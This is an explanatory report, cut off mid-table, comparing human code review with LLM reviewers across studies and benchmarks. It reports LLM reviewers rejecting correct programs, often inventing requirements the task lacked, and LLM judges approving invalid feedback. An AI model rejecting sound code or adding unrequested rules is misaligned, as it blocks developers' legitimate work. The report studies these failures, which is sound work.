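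This reply defends the practice of review, but it doesn't help a team that relies on an approval to mean that the code works. A reviewer can learn something about the payment code and still approve a bug that charges customers twice.

Reviewers give much more useful comments when they know the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Usefulness also fell as the number of files in the change grew, though the drop was noticeable only from about 20 files. Code authors may not be the best judges, since they might dismiss a correct objection, but the finding on familiarity agrees with the survey by Bacchelli and Bird, in which 82% of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more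 detailed. The experiments with unfamiliar code may therefore understate what a colleague who knows the code can find.

### Defects that get past review

Projects investigate security flaws carefully once they are found, which helps researchers study what reviewers miss. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which one got through. All came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. The study used a case-control design, in which researchers start from the outcome and look back for differences. The team gathered the two groups separately, so 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate.

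Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change was spread over more directories or touched a file that developers had already changed many times. They were more likely to catch it when the review took longer and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's code. Spreading a change over many directories plausibly makes a defect harder to see. The result for review time is harder to interpret, for the same reason as at Cisco. Catching a security defect itself makes the review longer, because the reviewer starts a discussion and the author has to fix the code.

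In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (2015), Bavota and Russo examined commits from three open-source projects that used the review tool Gerrit, to see whether reviewed code had fewer bugs afterwards. They counted a commit as reviewed if someone other than its author had reviewed it, and traced later bugs to commits in the usual way, through the lines that each fix repaired.

Researchers traced bugs to about 3% of the 5,337 reviewed commits in LibreOffice, a set of office programs, and about 6% of the 45,763 unreviewed ones. The odds were also about twice as high for unreviewed commits in Scilab, a program for numerical computing. If review were the only difference between the two groups, LibreOffice reviewers would have been stopping about half of the bad commits. That is close to what some of the experiments found, but the two results don't necessarily confirm each other.

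But projects don't choose at random which commits to review. Beller and colleagues mention that LibreOffice mostly reviewed code from new developers. Newcomers may make more mistakes, in which case the true benefit of review would be larger than the gap suggests. On the other hand, they may work on less important parts of the program, where fewer users run into bugs and fewer developers fix them. Their bugs would then be undercounted, because a bug counts against a commit only if someone fixes it.

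Besides human review, Gerrit uses a separate "verifier", often an automated program, to check that a change compiles and passes its tests. Those checks could explain some of the difference if unreviewed commits skipped them.

Bavota and Russo also considered whether commit size could explain the result, since larger commits are more likely to have a bug traced to them. But in LibreOffice and Scilab the reviewed commits were slightly larger than the unreviewed ones, so size can't explain why the reviewed commits had fewer bugs. This makes it more believable that review helped, although other differences between the commits could still explain the result.

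Comparisons between parts of a program give mixed results. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier work by McIntosh and colleagues on open-source projects linked review coverage, the share of changes that someone reviewed, to defects after release in only two of four releases. Participation, or how much reviewers engaged with the changes, was linked to defects more consistently. In a project like Chromium, which requires review of every change, coverage can't explain differences in defects because it doesn't vary.

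Shimagaki and colleagues repeated the analysis at Sony Mobile, on smartphone software with about 1,000 authors and 20,000 commits. They allowed for each component's size, earlier defects and similar factors, then tested whether review measures helped explain which components had at least one defect that users ran into after release. Review coverage, discussion length, the number of hasty reviews and the number of changes that authors had approved themselves did not help.

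Three other measures were linked to defects. Components with more code written in-house had fewer defects, and so did those whose changes were revised more before they were merged. Components in which authors were more often the only ones to test their changes had more defects. This last result suggests that an independent check matters, but there may be another explanation. One engineer said he tested his own changes because his component stretched from the hardware up to the user's application and nobody else could test it properly. Such components may be more prone to defects whoever tests them.

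Gerrit comments recorded only part of the reviewing at Sony Mobile, so the negative results there don't show that review was useless. Developers often discussed changes in person, and some held regular review meetings in Japanese. Review times were also misleading. A senior architect explained that reviewers handled urgent fixes first, so a small, simple change might wait for days before anyone looked at it. All 25 senior engineers who later answered a questionnaire agreed that priorities could make review times meaningless.

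None of these studies assigned changes to review at random. A company could do so by randomly letting some low-risk changes skip review and counting the bugs in both groups, though it would need a large number of changes if only a few per cent are defective. Review probably prevents some defects, because reviewers find functional problems and authors fix them, but the records don't support a precise estimate of how many.

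### How often people approve

Reviewers let most changes through with little revision. In two of Beller and colleagues' three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review without any change. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that more than 80% needed at most one round of revision in response to comments. The median change was only 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

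These figures don't measure how often reviewers withhold approval. "At most one round" covers both changes that reviewers approved immediately and changes that they sent back once, perhaps because of a serious bug. The open-source figure is closer to a rate of immediate approval, but it comes from two unusually disciplined projects.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) is the largest recent count, covering 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public GitHub repositories. The company sells a tool that quizzes people on a code change before they approve it, so it benefits if readers conclude that reviewers don't pay attention. Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals contained no words, even after excluding trivial changes, documentation and the work of bots. One in 23 merged pull requests received a formal request for changes. In repositories run by teams, about a third of pull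 requests were merged without an approval.

The one-in-23 figure for change requests is a lower limit on how often reviewers objected, and possibly a very low one. Reviewsaur's data covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out changes that a reviewer rejected and the author abandoned. Reviewers on GitHub can also ask for a correction in an ordinary comment without choosing "Request changes".

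An approval without comments is also ambiguous. Reviewsaur acknowledges that the reviewer may have discussed the change in a chat or at the author's desk, as many developers at Microsoft and Sony Mobile did. The reviewer may also have had nothing to add to a good change. Reviewsaur still treats the lack of visible engagement across so many pull requests as a finding in itself. This is a fair finding about the written record, since later readers can't tell from it what the reviewer checked.

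Very fast approvals are harder to excuse. Reviewsaur counted 509 that arrived sooner than anyone could have read the diff. Some of those reviewers may have read the code earlier, for example while helping to write it, but others probably approved it unread. Still, 509 is only about one for every 150 merged pull requests in the collection. It doesn't show that most wordless approvals were careless, and it can't detect a reviewer who leaves the page open for ten minutes before clicking the button. (The company also reports that wordless approvals have become more common since 2022, but that concerns the effects of AI on review.)

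A high approval rate can have different causes, even within one study. The median number of changes during review was zero for both GROMACS and the most recent ConQAT tasks. ConQAT's developers attribute this to two long-time collaborators, who wrote many of the recent tasks and needed little correction. For GROMACS, Beller and colleagues suggest that the reviewers were less strict. The median alone therefore doesn't show whether the code was good or the reviewers were lenient.

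Authors also adapt to review. Two engineers at Sony Mobile said they reread their own changes in the review tool before anyone else did, because mistakes were easier to spot in a different window. If authors prepare more carefully because they expect a strict reviewer, that reviewer will approve more of their changes.

Bavota and Russo traced later bugs to about 6% of the unreviewed LibreOffice commits. A reviewer who objected to all of those commits and no others would have approved about 94%, compared with 100% for someone who approved everything unread. A few objections to variable names could easily hide that difference.

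A better test would be whether changes approved with little comment lead to more bugs than similar changes that drew a lot of discussion, as they should if quiet reviewers are careless. Bavota and Russo compared the number of comments on reviewed commits that later led to a bug with the number on those that didn't. In LibreOffice the averages were 4.43 and 4.48 respectively, and the difference was also negligible in the Android code they studied. In Scilab, commits that led to bugs had drawn slightly fewer comments, but the difference was small and only borderline statistically significant. Comments aren't a pure measure of care, since a difficult change may attract more discussion and still have more bugs. But on this evidence, the number of comments isn't a reliable way to tell whether a reviewer has read the code.

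## Tests of LLM reviewers on changes with known problems

To score an LLM reviewer, researchers need a list of what it should have found in each change. They usually build this list either by tracing bugs reported later back to the pull requests that introduced them or by collecting the comments that human reviewers wrote at the time.

In the checkout example, if the team merged the change and a bug report followed, the expired discounts would be in the first key but not the second, because no reviewer had mentioned them. A colleague's request to rename "tmp2" would appear only in the second. A model that does badly against the first key has missed real faults, but one that does badly against the second may just have commented on different things from the reviewers.

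### Defects that came to light after the merge

Pereira and colleagues built their test from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues reported in open-source Python projects, each paired with the code that fixed it. Claude Opus 4.5 first screened out issues such as feature requests, leaving faults that an earlier change might have introduced. The researchers then traced each fault back through the lines its fix repaired, and kept it only if those lines led to exactly one pull request. That left 174 faults, 63 of them from Django, a framework for building websites.

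One of these defects is in Django's code for turning web addresses into links. The code removes punctuation from the end of an address, so that a full stop after it doesn't become part of the link. It chose where to cut based on one version of the address, then cut another version, which could be longer because "<" was written as "&lt". The cut could fall in the wrong place and leave stray letters outside the link.

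Each model received the title, description and diff and listed the bugs it could see. In a second setup, called Reflexion, it then got its own review back, with instructions to look for what it had missed. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial review tool. Three other LLMs judged whether any comment identified the known defect and whether the remaining comments were useful. The table gives the averages across the three judges:

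| | Known defects found in one pass | Found with Reflexion | Comments judged useful (with Reflexion, where used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 34% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 22% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7% | 13% | 61% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8% | not tested | 78% |

The projects had merged all 174 changes with the defects in them, so the original human reviewers score zero on this test by construction. The gap between the models' 33% and the 54% that Basili and Selby's code readers found doesn't show that people are better, because those readers were tested on all the faults in a program and the models only on faults that human reviewers had already let through. People had discussed these pull requests, which drew an average of 36 comments each.

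So the best systems found about a third of the defects that human reviewers let through. If these defects are typical of the ones that escape review, such systems would add substantially to human review. A developer would still have to pick out the right comment, because GPT-5.2 with Reflexion wrote about nine per change.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers should assist people and not control merges. Their results show that a team relying on one of these systems alone would have merged about two thirds of the defects, but not that a person would have stopped more of them.

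The gain from Reflexion is harder to interpret. The model was told that the first review had probably missed important bugs, and that it should keep an issue when in doubt. This encourages a lower threshold for reporting issues, so some of the extra detections may come from the model objecting more readily, without getting any better at telling good code from bad. Running both setups on sound changes would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark has none.

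Gemini Code Assist shows why a team shouldn't choose a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound. Judges often found its comments useful, yet it missed 92% of the known defects. The usefulness figures are also very uncertain. One judge considered 58% of the comments useful and another 98%, and the instructions told them to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The judges agreed much better about detection, estimating that the tool found between 7.5% and 8.6% of the known defects.

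The two GPT-5 models did better on high-severity defects, such as broken core functions, than on medium-severity ones. With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between the two levels. Only 13 defects were low-severity, too few for comparison.

Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the test rather than the models. Claude Opus 4.5 did the screening from the bug report and the fix, without seeing the pull request under test, so it could not check whether the defect was visible there. Tracing a defect through the repaired lines can also lead to the wrong change. In the checkout example, a developer might fix the expired discounts by editing the expiry code in the third file. The trace would then lead to the last change to that code, perhaps made years before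 anyone kept discounts in memory. An LLM reviewing that older change would be marked down for missing a bug that did not yet exist.

The scores could also be too high, because SWE-Bench is public and well known and the models may have seen its bug reports and fixes during training. It isn't possible to say which error is larger. In their setups, the four models also couldn't open other files or run code, which ruled out much of what a careful reviewer would do.

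### Comments that human reviewers made

Review comments are easier to collect than traced defects, and they cover maintainability as well as bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 merged pull requests with their review comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. (The abstract gives 15% to 31%, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21%.) Another LLM judged whether the models' findings matched the human reviewers' comments.

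This test also cannot show people doing worse than the model, because the human reviewers wrote the answer key. They score 100% by construction, just as they scored zero on the merged defects. Kumar acknowledges that there was no human baseline, but estimates that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the issues, citing Bacchelli and Bird. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed developers and classified comments, but did not measure how much two reviewers agree.

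The evidence on that question suggests a much lower figure. Experienced developers at Lucent who separately reviewed the same code usually had no suspected defects in common. So a model that matches a quarter of one person's comments isn't necessarily worse than a human reviewer. To find out, researchers would have to ask a second person to review the same pull requests without seeing the first review, and score that person against the same key.

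The instructions may also have limited how many human comments the models matched. They called for four to six issues per pull request, and each issue could match only one human comment. On a change with 20 distinct human comments, a review with six issues can match at most 30% of them.

Kumar chose changes that had prompted a lot of discussion. Each needed at least two substantial human comments, and a scoring system favoured long threads, several reviewers and requests for changes. This gives the models plenty to find, but many real reviews involve little or no discussion. Most of the approvals Reviewsaur counted contained no words. The results show how models perform on changes that people objected to, but provide little evidence about the routine changes that make up much of a reviewer's queue.

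The benchmark sorts changes by where the evidence for a problem lies, but the paper gives two incompatible breakdowns. In the first, the evidence is in the changed lines for 34% of changes, elsewhere in the same file for 40% and in other files for 26%. In the second, the figures are 66%, 21% and 12%, in the same order. The second set matches the paper's counts for each programming language, so it is probably correct. The discrepancy matters because a reviewer who sees only the diff has a fair chance of finding problems in the first group and very little chance in the last.

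In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared human reviewers' comments with ChatGPT's by hand. They read 739 human comments from 240 pull requests in Java and Python projects and discarded 292 that were unclear or suggested no improvement, such as thank-yous, leaving 447 from 179 pull requests. They then gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo each file that had received one of these comments, together with its diff, and asked it to list any issues.

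ChatGPT made the same suggestion in 45 of the 447 cases, or 10%. Including cases where it was vague or proposed a different solution brings the total to 103, or 23%. It missed some things that required no special knowledge of the project. In one change, a constant with "TIME" in its name had become a duration, and the human reviewer asked the author to rename it, but ChatGPT didn't comment on it. It also missed every faulty "if" condition that human reviewers had pointed out.

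ChatGPT made 1,189 comments that no human reviewer had made, and Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of them. They judged 115 (about 40%) to be meaningful, 68 to be wrong or irrelevant, and 86 to be too general to be much use, such as a request to double-check the change. They didn't know enough to judge the other 23. One comment identified a bug that human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a tool that manages security certificates for websites. The code was supposed to shorten two long lists of domains, but it overwrote the first list when the second was too long.

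Crupi and colleagues repeated the test on 155 of the pull requests, this time giving ChatGPT the title, the description, all the changed files and as many of the imported files as would fit. Its matches with the human comments fell from 10% to 4%. The share of pull requests in which it found nothing wrong rose from 4% to 56%, even though human reviewers had asked for an improvement in every one.

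Part of that rise may come from how objections were counted, because the original test handled files one at a time and so gave ChatGPT several chances to object to a pull request with several files. But the gap is very large, which suggests that a reviewer's apparent leniency can depend heavily on how much text the model receives at once. A team that saw 56% of its changes pass without comment might think its code had improved.

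Similarly, Kumar found that all eight models had a lower combined score when they received surrounding code as well as the diff. Kumar attributes this to the models' difficulty in keeping their attention on the changed lines. But every version of the input had to fit into 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), so the surrounding code may have displaced some of the diff.

Deciding whether an LLM's comment matches a human's also takes judgement. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) replaces some of that judgement with automated tests. It turns a human comment into a test, gives the LLM's review to a coding agent, and checks whether the agent's revised code passes. A review can pass with different wording from the human comment if it leads to the right repair, but a reasonable alternative repair can still fail. In one example, the human reviewer wanted a database field of type TextField,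 and the LLM suggested raising the maximum length of the existing field. The test checked for the word "TextField", so the LLM's review failed.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of answer key, which requires neither old bugs nor old comments. Zhang and colleagues had a model write its own version of a change from a description of what the change should do. They compared this version with the code that the project merged, and turned the differences into a checklist for reviewers. The weakness is that two programmers can solve a problem differently without either being wrong. An advantage is that 250 of the 2,500 cases have no bugs and the correct review is "No comment", so the test also penalises false rejections.

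### Reviews over several rounds

An author usually responds to comments with new code, and the reviewer then has to check whether the problem is gone. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested models on this with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, each covering at least two rounds of review. The model is given the current diff and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or back again.

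An LLM drew up the answer key from the reviewers' comments, and developers then checked it. About 65% of the defects concern maintainability and 35% function, roughly in line with the 75:25 split in older studies of human review. Zheng and colleagues also excluded pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs, so their test leaves out merged defects like those Pereira and colleagues collected.

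Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, finding 63% of the defects, and GPT-5.2 found 56%. On the other benchmarks, Haiku matched 31% of the issues in Kumar's test and GPT-5.2 found 33% of the merged defects. The most likely reason for the higher scores is that the input included the discussion. In later rounds, a model can identify many of the open defects from what a person has already written about them, which is a realistic task but much easier than being the first to notice a defect.

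Haiku gave the correct status for 80% of the defects it identified, and Qwen3 Max for only 44%. The most common error was to describe a resolved defect as new, which is a false objection but wouldn't let a bug through. A less common error, about 16% of the total, was to call an open defect resolved, which could let a bug through.

Zheng and colleagues also had programmers work out why models missed defects. The causes they identified were:

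| Cause of the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Losing track of an unresolved defect between rounds | 25.1% |
| Missing the effect of a change on other files | 23.4% |
| Missing a defect that required understanding what the code should do | 22.3% |
| Assuming that a partial fix had solved the problem | 15.2% |
| Trusting the author's claims without checking the code | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.5% |

In about a fifth of the misses, the model settled for a partial fix or trusted the code's author. These misses look most like leniency, because the model had some reason to think the problem was solved and accepted it too readily. The rest look more like failures of memory or understanding. The programmers assigned these labels by interpreting the output, so the proportions are approximate, but they suggest that a stricter reviewer would still have missed most of the same defects.

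Performance also declined as reviews got longer. Haiku's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, fell from 0.65 in round two to 0.53 in round five. GPT-5.2's score fell less, from 0.60 to 0.57. Most models scored much lower in round ten, but very few tasks last that long.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are old by late-2026 standards, and Yang and colleagues found rapid improvement on their 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs. By July, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%, counting only its top five findings for each change. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 78% of Opus 5's performance at 21% of the cost.

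Reviewers had flagged half of the bugs in this collection before the merge, and people discovered the other half afterwards. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs discovered after the merge, which are the closest equivalent to the merged defects on which GPT-5.2 scored 33%. It also reported fewer findings per change, so its higher score didn't come from simply reporting more problems. But the improvement can't all be credited to the model, because Opus 5 could also search a working copy of the repository and the bugs came from a different collection.

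That access may explain why extra context may have helped here but hurt in the older tests, where ChatGPT received a large block of files and had to find the relevant part. An agent can find where the program uses a function, read that file and ignore the rest. In the checkout example, it could search for everything that touches discounts and find the expiry code.

DoorDash, the delivery company, tested its own production reviewer on 105 cases. In this reviewer, one model acts as a scout and a second then reviews the change. It scored 53.6% on a detection scale that counts a critical defect eight times as much as a low-severity one. GPT-5.5 without a scout scored 30.7%. The production reviewer used Claude models, so some or all of the difference could come from the models rather than the scouting.

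Yang and colleagues also report that agents performed worse in large industrial repositories, so the 71.9% may not hold for a company with millions of lines of private code. A company that can trace past bugs to the changes that introduced them would learn more by testing the tool on those changes.

### How far people and models overlap

The two halves of Yang and colleagues' collection make it possible to compare what people and a model found in the same changes. Applying the detection rates for Opus 5 to 500 bugs of each kind gives:

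| | People flagged the bug before the merge | People found the bug only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 found it | 398 | 321 |
| Opus 5 missed it | 102 | 179 |

People and the model together would have caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs, compared with 719 for the model alone and 500 for people alone. Yang and colleagues set the 500 themselves by choosing equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so it doesn't measure how often people catch bugs in practice. If people caught only 30%, then at the same rates people and the model would together catch about 75%. In both cases, people and the model each catch a worthwhile number of bugs that the other misses.

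However, Opus 5's misses aren't independent of people's. It did 15 percentage points worse on the bugs that people had missed, so some bugs seem to be hard for both. Multiplying the two miss rates together would therefore underestimate how many bugs get past both.

These results show far more overlap than the 10% that Crupi and colleagues found, but the models and answer keys are very different. Confirmed bugs are a narrower category than everything a reviewer mentions, so a newer model may well find most of the bugs that people flag and still make few of their other comments.

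*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) offers some support for this. It covers reviews of changes to the files, mostly written guidance, that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers had the change and the full repository, and the best found only 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Objections that something was missing made up 24.6% of people's comments and 5.4% of the AI reviewers'. The AI reviewers commented more often on formatting (19.0% compared with 2.8%). Written rules can't be tested by running them, so people's advantage may be smaller for ordinary code.

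Human reviewers also write comments that a model has little chance of matching, and a model that fails to match them hasn't necessarily missed a defect. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classified 31% of people's comments on human-written code as attempts to understand it, including questions about the author's intent. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge of the project, such as the location of an existing file that does something similar.

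Project conventions also explain part of the gap between AI and human reviewers. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) examined 156 human findings that an AI system had missed. About a third concerned conventions specific to the project and another 18% concerned style or typos, none of which the system was meant to look for. The overlap between the system's findings and human findings also depended on how thorough the human reviewers had been. When they left three comments or fewer, 82% of the system's findings were new, whereas when they left at least ten, 52% of its findings matched theirs. A high share of new findings may therefore be due as much to a hurried human review as to the model's ability to find problems.

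It is less clear which types of defect models detect best. In MCR-Bench, the average detection rate across seven models was highest for missing checks, such as a failure to handle an empty value, at 56%. It was about 50% for logic errors and 39% for problems with how the code was organised. The models also found a larger share of major defects (52%) than of trivial ones (41%), which doesn't fit the common complaint that LLM reviewers find only small problems.

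*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found contrary evidence when it compared the topics of 2,000 AI reviews with those of human reviews. Best practices and standards made up 30.8% of the AI output, more than four times the human share, while security made up 2.0%, compared with 19.1% for people. But 19.1% is unusually high for human reviewers. In the Microsoft sample, only five of 570 comments concerned security.

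Both results can be right because, as with human reviewers, the mix of comments doesn't show what share of each kind of defect a model detects. The mix would also depend on the model's instructions. The more consistent finding is that people contribute knowledge of the project and its purpose, which a model can't always get from the code.

### Hunting for vulnerabilities

News that an AI agent has found serious flaws in a well-known program doesn't contradict these detection rates, because searching a program for flaws is a different task from reviewing a change. If an agent found 20 vulnerabilities in a web browser's code, the result could be valuable, but nobody would know whether the browser had 25 vulnerabilities or 2,000, so there would be no detection rate. The agent can also spend its time where flaws seem likely and give up on anything that leads nowhere. A reviewer has to decide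 on the particular change that arrives, and every flaw it misses lowers its detection rate.

An agent hunting for vulnerabilities can also test whether a suspected bug is real, for example by running the program with an input that might crash it. This lets it pursue many weak leads and report only those it has confirmed. Someone reading a diff has to judge from the code alone, unless the review setup lets them run it. The agent is also told from the start to look for vulnerabilities, a hint that reviewers of ordinary changes don't get.

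The choice of answer key also matters in these tests. *PROBE: Frontier Coding Agents Find Different Bugs Than Maintainers Fix* (2026) raises a problem with any key made up of past fixes. Under such a key, an agent gets no credit for finding a real bug that the project never fixed, though the same find would count as a success in a bug hunt.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) brings the two tasks closer together. It tests current agents on 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities, without showing them the later fixes. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but each still missed at least about a quarter of the flaws. Agents also reviewed the fixed version of each change. This is a demanding check of whether they understood the flaw, because a reviewer that objects to anything resembling a vulnerability will flag the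 fixed version too.

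## Experiments on whether LLMs approve too much or reject too much

The tests in the previous section mostly measured what LLM reviewers missed. Studies that also measured false rejections seem to contradict each other. In one, LLMs accepted nearly everything, including most of what was wrong. In another, they rejected between a fifth and nine tenths of correct programs.

### Judges that accept bad feedback

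The main evidence that LLMs are too agreeable comes from *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on each of 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking it invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code the student hadn't written.

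Most of the LLM judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their task was to decide whether somebody else's comment on a program was right, which is closer to checking a reviewer's work than to reviewing a pull request. The prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's, and its worked example showed a judge accepting a comment as valid. Either detail may have made the judges more likely to accept feedback.

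A judge that flags 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones objects six times as often to the bad ones, so AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary from the team's research centre, goes too far in describing such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". The judge's ability to tell the two apart (d′) is about 1.08, whereas a rubber stamp would score zero. Its threshold for objecting (c) is very high, at about 1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught far more of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′ was almost the same, at 1.07, but its c was only 0.45, so it was no better at telling good feedback from bad and just objected more readily.

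Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, so they measured how far the judges' estimates were from the experts'. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 was off by as much as 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired malformed answers. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges object, cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

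The veto is much better at estimating the share of bad feedback than at identifying which items are bad. It caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. About 7.5% of all items were invalid, so in a batch of 1,000 the veto would catch 23 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly reject 42 good ones. The total of 65 rejections is close to 75 because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. That estimate is good enough for comparing models, but a team that used the same rule to block bad changes would let through more than two thirds of them. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of four by checking it against the experts' labels, so the rule may do less well on other material.

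More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. The models may share a blind spot, in which case adding more judges wouldn't help. The experts could also have mislabelled some of these items. So few items were labelled invalid that if the experts had wrongly given that label to just 2% of all items, those mistakes would make up over a quarter of the invalid group.

### Reviewers that reject correct programs

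*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that LLMs reject correct code too often. Jin and Chen collected over 700 small programming tasks from three public benchmarks, with one correct and one buggy solution for each. They gave five models the task description and one solution at a time, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models judged the code without running it. The shortest of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

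These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. In each cell, the first figure is the share of buggy programs that the model passed and the second is the share of correct programs that it rejected:

| | Yes or no | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 58.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
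| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

With the bare question, GPT-4o and Claude had identical error rates. Asking for an explanation and a fix nearly tripled GPT-4o's false rejections, while Claude's rose much less. GPT-4o gained very little, because it had passed only four buggy programs with the bare question. With the longest prompt it passed none, but it wrongly rejected 77 more programs.

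Most of this looks like a change in threshold. With the correction for perfect scores, GPT-4o's c falls from about −0.65 to −1.68 and Claude's from −0.65 to −1.00. A negative c means the reviewer objects on little evidence. GPT-4o's d′ also falls, from 2.55 to 2.13, but d′ can't be measured precisely when a reviewer catches every bug.

Jin and Chen sorted the models' stated reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them:

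- The model said that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail (48.2%).
- It held the program to a requirement that the task didn't contain (14.1%).
- It reported a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, where there was none (13.2%).
- It misread the task (11.7%).

These models rarely complained about style or speed, so such complaints don't explain most of their rejections of good code. Some rejections may be defensible because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a short description can allow several behaviours, and the benchmark's solution follows only one.

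They also tested a way to overturn mistaken rejections. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, software ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed, the software usually changed the verdict to an approval. Across the five models, this cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, and GPT-4o then approved 1.8% of the buggy programs. But the software ran the benchmark's own tests along with some new ones. A team reviewing a new feature seldom has such a complete set, and would have less need for the reviewer's opinion if it did.

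An earlier study supports the finding on harshness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to approve or reject code and to correct it if needed. When given the task description, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 57.9% of the correct HumanEval solutions and Gemini 33.3%. Gemini's rate is close to the 34.1% that Jin and Chen got with their longest prompt. GPT-4o's is lower than their 73.2%, but far above the rate they got with the bare question.

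Cihan and colleagues also tested the models on 492 programs written by older AI tools, 258 of which were wrong. The ranking reversed on this set, with GPT-4o right 68.50% of the time and Gemini 63.89%. Rejecting every program would have been right 52% of the time. GPT-4o more often rejected correct programs and Gemini more often approved incorrect ones, so GPT-4o did better when many of the programs were wrong.

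Some newer models do much better. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of short hardware designs written in Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe chips. Each pair had one correct design and one that failed its tests, usually because of a real mistake by an LLM. The results for six of the models were:

| | Buggy designs passed | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
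| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

All the models except Llama passed very few buggy designs, and they differed mostly in how many good ones they rejected. Haiku's results show that a model can avoid both mistakes on code of this size.

A harsh reviewer can also get credit for bugs it hasn't understood. Mahmud checked the explanations and found that Llama flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Across all the models, 94% of correct detections included the right explanation, so this is mainly a problem with the weakest reviewers.

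The bugs in Jin and Chen's HumanEval pairs were planted, so the low rates of false approval may understate how often models approve code with real bugs. Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, perhaps because a planted bug changes one visible symbol in otherwise good code.

### Whole patches

LLM reviewers do much worse on changes to large programs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, the web framework. Every patch passed the ordinary tests for its task. With the help of stricter tests and checks against the official fix, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models received the original issue report and a copy of the repository, and could run commands and write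 their own tests. This is close to reviewing a pull request that has passed its automated checks but has no description from its author.

Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. More effort led to fewer false approvals:

| | Wrong patches approved at low effort | Wrong patches approved at high effort |
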